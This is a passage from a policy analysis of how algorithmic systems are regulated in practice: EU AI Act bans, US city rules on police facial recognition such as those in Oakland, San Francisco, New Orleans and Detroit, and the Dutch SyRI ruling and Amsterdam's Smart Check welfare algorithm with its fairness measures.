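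The lawmakers answered that the bans are "closely tailored", and the defence for providers with adequate safeguards addresses much of the concern about liability. But companies still have an incentive to block too much, because they cannot be sure in advance which safeguards an authority will find adequate.

A more general objection is that AI changes too quickly for outright bans. A law that forbids a particular technique may soon be obsolete, or may stop a beneficial use that nobody had thought of. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention nudifiers, which shows how quickly a list of bans can become outdated. But the new bans cover a result, such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person without consent, whatever technique produces it. The required safeguards also change with the state of the art, and Article 112 of the Act provides for a yearly review of the list of bans. EDRi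 and its partners wanted lawmakers to use that review for the nudifier ban, with time for consultation, instead of adding it to an unrelated amendment.

Another advantage of bans in a fast-moving field is that they can start without technical standards. The original bans in Article 5 took effect on schedule in February 2025, unlike the high-risk duties.

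## City rules on police facial recognition in the United States

The United States has no federal law on police facial recognition, whereas the EU set rules for its 27 countries in one law. The limits in the United States come from states, city councils, police boards and lawsuits. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, while Detroit allows it under strict rules that followed a wrongful arrest.

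Most American police use face recognition after a crime. An investigator submits a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera, and the software searches a database of arrest or driving-licence photographs for faces that resemble the one in the image. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone the software finds is the wrong person.

### The ACLU's model law

In September 2016 the ACLU and its partners launched a campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. In *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*, the ACLU objects that in most cities the police decide in secret which surveillance technology to buy. The privacy group Restore the Fourth explains in *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* that police can often avoid a budget vote as well, because federal grants, police foundations or wealthy donors pay for the equipment.

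The campaign offers cities a model bill, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), with the following procedure:

1. The agency writes an impact report, which explains how the technology works, where the agency would use it, what it costs, how it might harm civil rights and what would prevent that harm.
2. The agency also writes a use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses, how long it will keep the data and who may receive them.
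3. It publishes both documents at least 21 days before a public hearing.
4. Residents testify, and the city council votes. The council may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the proposal protects civil rights.
5. Every year the agency reports how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, and any complaints or violations. The council then decides whether the use may continue.

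The agency needs the council's approval before it applies for a grant, borrows equipment, puts an old system to a new use or agrees to share data. It must also submit the technology it already has, and stop using any that the council has not approved within 180 days. Anyone may sue over a violation, and the city pays the legal costs of a plaintiff who wins. The agency must delete illegally collected data, and the city cannot use it as evidence.

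The bill gives residents somewhat less power than the campaign's name implies. They get a hearing, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but the council decides. Still, before the council votes, residents see a document that the police would otherwise have kept private, and they can vote the council out.

In December 2026, ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* counted 26 jurisdictions with such laws, home to nearly 18 million people. Restore the Fourth counts only 15 on an undated page, and notes that New York City's charter gives the council no authority to refuse police technology, so the city's law merely requires the police to publish information. New York has more than 8 million residents, nearly half of the ACLU's total.

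Cities have also been reluctant to adopt the bill's penalties. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that almost all of these laws require a vote by elected officials, but several let people sue and only three keep illegally obtained data out of court.

Atlanta passed a weaker law on 7 December 2026. It sorts the city's surveillance technology into three tiers and creates a seven-member review panel that can recommend changes (Abusaid, 2026, *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation*). According to a comparison the ACLU of Georgia published just before the vote, only the top tier, which includes face recognition but not licence plate readers, needs a public hearing and council approval. The ACLU of Georgia (2026) called the result a missed opportunity. Jason Dozier, the council member who introduced the ordinance, called it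 a first step and said the city did not have a list of the surveillance tools its police used.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland, California, added a permanent citizens' commission, the Privacy Advisory Commission, to this procedure. It has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the city as a whole and one for the mayor's representative. Two seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

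Departments bring their impact reports and use policies to the commission before going to the council. The commission can endorse a proposal, oppose it or suggest changes, but cannot block it. A draft of the law, the City of Oakland's *Oakland surveillance technology ordinance* (2017), gave the commission 90 days to offer an opinion, after which the department could go to the council without one.

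The commission has still had considerable influence. Greenblatt, in *What Cities Can Learn from the Nation's Only Privacy Commission*, credits it with most of the work on the city's surveillance ordinance and its ban on municipal face recognition. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) extended the ban on city use to other biometric surveillance and to predictive policing software.

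A dispute in 2025 shows the limits of an advisory role. The police wanted a new policy and a two-year contract with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras photograph passing vehicles and record their number plates. They planned to keep about 290 plate readers, add up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and connect private cameras to the system. The system reads plates instead of faces, but it has to go through the same procedure.

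In October the commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council reject the policy. One concern was that police in other states had searched Flock's data to help immigration authorities (Briefly, *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*). On 18 November more than 100 people signed up to speak before a council committee, most of them against the contract, and the committee deadlocked 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). Another committee then sent the plan to the full council, which approved it 7–1 in December. The resolution allowed spending of up to $2,252,500 and waived competitive bidding (Oakland Police Department, *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*).

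The council did attach conditions, which Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists:

- The city may not share data with immigration authorities, or with other states' investigations into reproductive or gender-related health care.
- Any new data-sharing arrangement needs approval from two parties.
- Independent auditors must check the system every quarter.
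- The city must invite competing bids within 18 months.

The first two conditions address the commission's worry about where the data would go, so its opposition probably had some effect. But speakers at the hearing had raised the same worry, and a lawsuit had also challenged the city's data sharing, so the conditions cannot be credited to the commission alone. Some of its members resigned during the dispute.

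The following summer the commission heard that licence plate data had already leaked. According to minutes in its *September 10th Special Meeting PAC Agenda* (2026), the police had cut off the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves police forces across the region. The centre had searched Oakland's plate data 374 times between October 2024 and November 2025, and 226 of these searches related to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The minutes list the matter as a violation of a state law on plate data. The police discovered it by checking their own search records.

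### San Francisco's ban and the searches that followed

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, when its council, the Board of Supervisors, passed an ordinance by eight votes to one (Thompson, 2019, *Police in San Francisco banned from using facial recognition technology*). Departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*). The ordinance also introduced a version of the ACLU's approval procedure for other surveillance technology.

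San Francisco began reviewing its policies after a plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen vehicle and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Campaigners also had evidence from a 2018 test of facial recognition, in which the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and it wrongly matched 28 of them with people in arrest photographs. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the software's confidence threshold too low for police work. Green's case is a better answer to that objection than the test is, because officers acted on a computer's mistake without checking it, and a higher threshold makes mistakes rarer but does not make officers check.

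San Francisco's ban changed little for the police at first. They had tried face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it in 2019, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. Businesses, residents, the airport and the port were exempt. Like the EU's ban on nudifiers, the ban did not require any powerful public body to give up something it relied on.

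MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban. In 2020 and 2021, officers sought help from an intelligence centre and from the police in neighbouring Daly City to identify suspects in stabbings, a robbery and an assault. None of the searches found a match. The department admitted that the requests violated the ordinance and said it had not authorised them, but it faced no consequences from the city.

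The five requests are known because the ordinance requires the police to report each year on their surveillance technology. There may have been other, unreported requests. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan that the police also sent wanted notices to neighbouring forces, which might run the pictures through their own software without being asked. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

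Austin, Texas, had a similarly worded ban. MacMillan found that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to Clearview AI. In smaller cities, the police sometimes interpreted the bans to suit themselves. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) quotes a police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, who thought her officers could use results from businesses and other agencies, although the ACLU's Chad Marlow said the city's law had no such exception.

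San Francisco's voters then loosened the approval procedure in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy for it to the supervisors. This undermines the main idea of the model law, which is to hold the vote while it is still easy to refuse. After a year, the police have trained their officers and can point to arrests, so supervisors who refuse will seem to be taking away something that works.

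### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans once banned police facial recognition, but the police used it anyway for years. In 2022 the city council replaced the ban with an ordinance that allowed some searches, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The ordinance still did not allow live scanning of people in the street, which the EU also forbids police to do in most cases.

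In New Orleans, Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, did the scanning instead of the police. It had put more than 200 face recognition cameras on bars, hotels and homes (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*). The system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers' phones. These alerts went on for about two years (French, 2025). The police paused them in April 2025, when the *Washington Post* was asking about them, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025).

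Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, the head of the New Orleans police, concluded that the alerts probably violated the ordinance and asked the council to change it. She argued that live alerts had proved their value after the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025 and in May, when ten men escaped from the city's jail and Project NOLA's cameras tracked one of them (Biometric Update, *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). The council member behind the proposal withdrew it in August, and his spokesperson said it needed further study.

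The example of an escaped prisoner supports her case because the police know exactly whom they want and the public has a clear interest in finding him. But searching for ten fugitives is a much narrower use than sending alerts for two years about anyone on a private group's list. The council could have authorised only the search for fugitives. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana as saying that the ordinance permitted face recognition but not live scanning by an outside organisation.

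### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police ran a still from the security video through face recognition, which returned an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams. They included his picture in a lineup of six photos, which they showed to someone who worked for Shinola but had not been there during the theft. That person picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him at home for a theft he had not committed.

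Williams sued the city in April 2021 with help from the ACLU and law students at the University of Michigan. He alleged that a detective had left out important facts, misleading the judge who issued the warrant, and that Detroit had neither a policy on face recognition nor proper training when it searched for him (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

In 2019 Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body that oversees the police, limited facial recognition searches to violent crimes and home invasions and barred arrests based on a match alone. Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

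The rule failed to protect her because officers could combine a match with a photo line-up. The software picks someone who looks very similar to the culprit. When a witness then sees that person beside five people who look less like the culprit, the witness will often choose the same face because of that resemblance. The line-up therefore largely repeats the match, even though the police appear to have two pieces of evidence. Written warnings do not solve this. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most known wrongful arrests, the police had received a warning that a match was not an identification.

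The city settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and accepted detailed rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- **Arrests.** Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for an arrest warrant, on the basis of a match alone or a match plus a line-up. They need additional, independent and reliable evidence. Two commanding officers must approve in writing.
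- **Line-ups.** Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence connects the suspect with the crime, and a match does not count. The photograph may not come from the face recognition search. Only somebody who saw the culprit in person may act as a witness, and the officer who shows the pictures must not know which one is the suspect.
- **Training.** The department must run an agreed training programme for four years, and officers must complete training before they request a search.
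- **Past cases.** Within 180 days, the department had to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. It had to notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence.
- **Disclosure.** If the case leads to charges, the police must give prosecutors the search report, including the original image and anything that might make the match unreliable. Defence lawyers must also learn of the search, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

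For four years the police may not propose weakening these protections, and they must send the ACLU any change they propose. The court can enforce the agreement until 28 June 2028. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the rules the best in the nation for police who insist on using the technology, but calls any police use deeply problematic.

Detroit's use of face recognition has since fallen steeply. The following figures come from the local news site BridgeDetroit, which obtained them from the police and the board:

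| Year | Searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% produced a possible match |
| 2023 | About 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 28 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 9 | One produced a lead |

The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules, which is plausible, since a match is much less useful when officers need other evidence before they can hold a line-up. But the settlement may not explain the whole fall. The search forms attached to it are marked as revised in December 2023, so the department had begun tightening its procedures after Woodruff's arrest but before the settlement.

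Compliance with the other terms is harder to judge. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had completed the audit of past cases, but could not immediately supply the findings, which matter to anyone in prison because of a match and a line-up. The Board of Police Commissioners receives weekly reports on the searches, but the City of Detroit's *Performance Audit of the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners* (2026) concluded that the board's core operations were neither efficient nor effective. The auditors were assessing the board in general, but a poorly run board is unlikely to read the reports closely.

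### Wrongful arrests and solved crimes

BridgeDetroit reported in 2026 that the ACLU knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false facial recognition matches. MacMillan had counted seven in 2024, and six of those arrested were Black. In June 2026 another man sued over an arrest in Florida (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026).

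The count of fourteen, small for a whole country, includes only people who learned that a facial recognition search had led police to them. Police rarely mention these searches in their reports, and prosecutors in most places need not disclose them, so someone who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail might never learn of one. Nobody can calculate an error rate because no one knows how many searches American police run, though supporters of the technology once described Williams's case as an isolated mistake. Detroit accounts for three of the known cases, which may partly reflect how closely lawyers and journalists have watched its police.

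Police argue that the technology finds suspects whom officers would otherwise miss, and individual cases support this. In Austin, a search from Leander gave officers a name for a man who had allegedly charged at someone with a knife. Michigan's state police also say that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive.

Examples like this show that face recognition sometimes helps, but not how often. Detroit should know, since it spent almost $2.4 million on the technology and its policy requires a yearly evaluation that includes the number of cases the technology assisted. Yet the police department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often a search had led to an arrest or a conviction. The ACLU's model law expects a city council to compare the crimes solved with the risk to innocent people, which it cannot do without such data.

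Evidence about the ordinances themselves is also thin and comes largely from their supporters. Restore the Fourth reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests for plate readers and video analysis software after councillors objected to the impact reports. In neighbouring Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership with Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring. Both examples suggest that having to justify a purchase in public can deter it. They offer little evidence of whether police obey the rules for technology they already have, and the record in San Francisco and New Orleans is discouraging.

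### What makes a local limit hold

In Detroit, it mattered how clearly the rule defined the forbidden act. The 2019 rule barred arrests based solely on a facial recognition match, but an officer could honestly believe that a line-up counted as additional evidence. Under the settlement, a supervisor can check the file to see whether independent evidence existed before the line-up. Clear wording does not guarantee compliance, however, since officers broke San Francisco's equally clear ban.

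Whether a city knew about a violation depended on records. San Francisco's supervisors learned of five searches because the police had to report them. New Orleans learned about the live alerts mainly because reporters asked. Someone outside the police also has to read the records and be willing to object. Oakland's commission does this in public meetings, whereas Detroit relies on a struggling board and the ACLU's lawyers.

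San Francisco and Detroit differ most in what happens after a violation. San Francisco's ordinance lets people sue only if a department has not corrected a violation within 30 days, which is of little use when officers have already finished the search. In Detroit, Williams's lawyers can return directly to the federal judge, who can order the police to comply and may make the city pay legal costs. Commanders who might have to explain a bad arrest to a judge have a strong reason to refuse a doubtful request.

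Court remedies like this are hard to get. This one took an innocent man's arrest, three years of litigation and free legal help, and it covers a single police department. The ACLU's model law would give anyone a permanent right to sue, even before an arrest, but few cities have adopted it. A police chief's policy is quicker to obtain and easier to reverse. Milwaukee's chief banned face recognition in early 2026 after public opposition, although cases that relied on earlier searches are still in the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Detroit's protection is also temporary, because from July 2028 the police can propose weaker rules and the Board of Police Commissioners can approve them by an ordinary vote.

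## Welfare fraud algorithms in the Netherlands

In 2020, a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, after a coalition of rights groups, benefit recipients' representatives and a trade union federation challenged the law behind it. The following year, Amsterdam began consulting benefit recipients about its own algorithm, Smart Check. They told the city to abandon it, but the city tested it on real applicants anyway.

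The childcare benefits scandal had by then made many people distrust such systems. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts these events as part of a joint investigation of Smart Check by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

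### What SyRI did and who sued

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies combine their records on residents and search them for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education and debts. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to approve a project in a particular area. An agency then merged their files, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The ministry decoded and reviewed the matches and sent the participating bodies a "risk report" on each person it thought they should investigate.

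For example, someone might claim a single person's benefit while another agency's files showed two adults at the address. A risk report could lead to an investigation, and the person might never learn why it had started. The report itself did not cut anyone's benefits.

Four local authorities (Eindhoven, Haarlem, Capelle aan den IJssel and Rotterdam) used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

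Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. The organisations were the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association of independent therapists, and the National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients. The union federation FNV joined the case on their side. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief in which he warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

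### Why the law failed the privacy test

Dutch judges cannot strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a binding treaty. The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right if it has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and does no more than is necessary in a democratic society.

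The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that SyRI's law did not meet this standard. It accepted the government's aim, because fraud undermines support for the welfare system, and agreed that the state may use new technology against it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy:

- **Secrecy.** The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. The judges therefore could not even settle a dispute between the parties about how advanced the technology was.
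- **No notice.** The law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or that a risk report about them existed. Someone who does not know about a report cannot challenge it.
- **Possible discrimination.** Because the authorities used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, it might have linked risk to low income or a migrant background. Without access to the model, nobody could check whether the safeguards prevented this.

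The court found that the law made discrimination by SyRI too hard to rule out, but not that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. This helped the claimants, who could not have proved bias in a model they had never seen. It also meant that a more open system might be upheld.

The legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020) noted another limit to the ruling, which found the legislation in conflict with Article 8 only "insofar as" it concerned the use of SyRI. Other data sharing under the same act could continue, and so could risk models that cities had built themselves. Lighthouse Reports later found that Rotterdam's own model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch.

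The government did not appeal. SyRI's closest successor is the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025. It lets four existing partnerships of public bodies pool data, mainly to combat organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The trade magazine Computable reported that opponents, again including the FNV and the National Client Council, called it the "Big Brother law". Parliament passed it despite their objections, but the act requires the partnerships to notify people when exchanging data about them, which SyRI's law did not.

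### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, told journalists that the city had "wrongly harassed people" in such cases.

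Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision about whom to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution to the score for each piece of information and adds them up, so staff can see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised the total. Smart Check used 15 such features, including earlier benefit claims, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and an official still made the final decision.

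The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could flag that group too often as well. The city also acknowledged that labelling a case "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement.

### Four measures of fairness

Omitting nationality from a model does not guarantee that it treats nationalities equally, because other features may be more common in one group. The city therefore compared the results by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

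| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the people it flags need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

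The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. The fourth result differed because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The aim is defensible, but this measure makes the gap look smaller than the first and third measures do. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly. By the false positive rate, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 70% more likely to face an investigation than their Dutch counterparts. The city's figure is lower because it divided the needless investigations by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating, and the data contained proportionally more such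 people among non-Dutch applicants. If staff had unfairly labelled some non-Dutch applicants as needing investigation, none of the four measures would reveal it.

### The correction and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

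The developers corrected the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors. In tests, wrongful flags became almost equal for the two groups, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

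The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* says April to July. The results were poor:

- The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, although the city had built it to send fewer.
- It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.
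- It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.
- It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations arose because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model therefore greatly overestimated how common problems were, and the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags.

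Nobody has explained the reversed bias as easily. Some of the difference between women and men may be due to chance, since the pilot was small. But the city needed evidence that the model was fair, and it now had three conflicting sets of results. Lighthouse Reports' evidence also has limits. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

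### Fairer by nationality, less fair to parents

Lighthouse Reports also found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city had not checked for it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Take 200 applicants who have all filled in their forms correctly, so that every flag is a mistake:

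| Applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, with children | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Western, without children | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-Western, with children | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-Western, without children | 80 | 15 | 10 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 10 of the 100 Western applicants and 20 of the 100 non-Western ones. Afterwards it wrongly flags 15 of each, so a test by nationality shows no bias.

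But wrongful flags rose from 10 to 15 among the 50 parents and fell from 20 to 15 among the 150 people without children. Parents used to be one and a half times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged (20% against 13%), and now they are three times as likely (30% against 10%). The total is still 30, but the correction has moved five wrongful flags from non-Western people without children to Western parents, perhaps because the model now relies less on previous addresses and more on housing situation.

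The developers could add parenthood to the test and correct for that too, but then they would have to check combinations such as women with children and young parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made this objection in a letter to officials, warning that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that this would be hard to notice.

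The measures can also conflict with each other. When groups differ in the share of their applications that really need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on all four measures. As reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. Politicians and the people concerned should decide which gap matters most, and data scientists have no special authority to settle the question.

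### What the Participation Council said

Amsterdam already had an official body through which benefit recipients could give their opinion, the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's regulation, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), gave the council up to 15 members, with at least five seats for recipients and the rest for organisations that represented them. The council could advise on any welfare policy, whether or not the city asked. The city had to consider this advice expressly, but the council had no power to decide policy.

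City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. Some of the members' objections were about bias. Members thought the city was considering too many variables and that some, such as age, could lead to discrimination. The city reduced the number of variables and removed age.

They mainly objected to having the system at all. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part.

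The argument about proportion is good but not conclusive. A caseworker already read every application, so the honest 97% of applicants faced scrutiny even without Smart Check. But it would have given each of them a risk score based on how strangers with similar records had behaved. When so few applications are fraudulent, even a fairly accurate model will flag many honest people.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that everyone on the council had opposed the plan. She and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried more about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

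Officials answered the objections about design and went ahead despite the others. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. The council objected to the purpose of Smart Check, so he may have been right that no change to the model would have satisfied its members. But calling this objection emotion gave the city a reason not to answer it.

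The council's position was probably not unusual among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on what recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, reports that offering a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of the technology.

Amsterdam's own descriptions of Smart Check do not mention that the citizens consulted had asked the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and says that the council "provided valuable input".

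### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that the pilot had shown to contain "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

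The timing suggests that the pilot's results led the city to end the project. The city continued for 20 months after the council told it to stop, but dropped the project within a few months of seeing the results. If Smart Check had performed as well on new applicants as it had in the tests, Amsterdam would probably have kept it despite the council's objections.

The council's only certain achievement is therefore the shorter list of variables. The council may also have made the project harder to defend. Groot Wassink expected criticism from political parties, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions mounting political pressure. But the elected city council had hardly been involved. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said officials told members about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and did not ask them to vote.

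The SyRI claimants had no say in that system's design, but they could ask a court to apply a binding rule. The Participation Council advised Amsterdam on Smart Check before the city used it on anyone, which is the best time to object, but the city was free to reject its advice. A lawsuit against Smart Check would have been harder to win on the grounds that defeated SyRI, because Amsterdam had put the model in a public register and immediately gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents it requested.

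### The caseworkers' own bias

To evaluate the model, Amsterdam also had to measure bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few governments do. The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision too favoured a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Their argument is strong. In the pilot, the model disadvantaged the same two groups as the caseworkers, and a city can test a model before using it and adjust it afterwards. Without the project, Amsterdam might never have learned about its caseworkers' bias.

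Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. Her reply is consistent, since someone who thinks officials treat applicants unfairly has no reason to want a model trained on those officials' decisions. Cancelling Smart Check did not improve the caseworkers' decisions, so the city still has to do that.

The city has been slow to do this. In 2025 the journalists reported that it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to city councillors apparently drafted in 2024, said that bias was impossible to prevent completely because everyone has some. A second official checks each decision, and the city planned a trial of random checks alongside those that staff start because of a suspicion. The plan is sensible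 because officials who investigate only the people they suspect can't find out how many errors they would have found among everyone else.

### Dutch practice since the pilot

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after stopping Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and did not mention the algorithm. For the next year, the city consulted recipients' organisations without formal rules.

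In January 2025 Amsterdam created a new Advisory Council under its *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new council has more staff support but can still only advise. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the people who know most about how the city handled Smart Check. An amendment in October 2025 reserved at least 6 of the 12 possible seats for welfare recipients or representatives of their organisations.

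National policy has concentrated on telling people when an algorithm has selected them. In March 2025 parliament asked the government to always tell people when automated risk selection had led to a decision. State secretary E. van Marum replied in November that if risk selection prompts a check and the check leads to a decision, the decision must mention the risk selection (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He gave priority to fraud checks but warned that some agencies would find the change very difficult or even impossible. He did not promise that people would be told why an algorithm had selected them.

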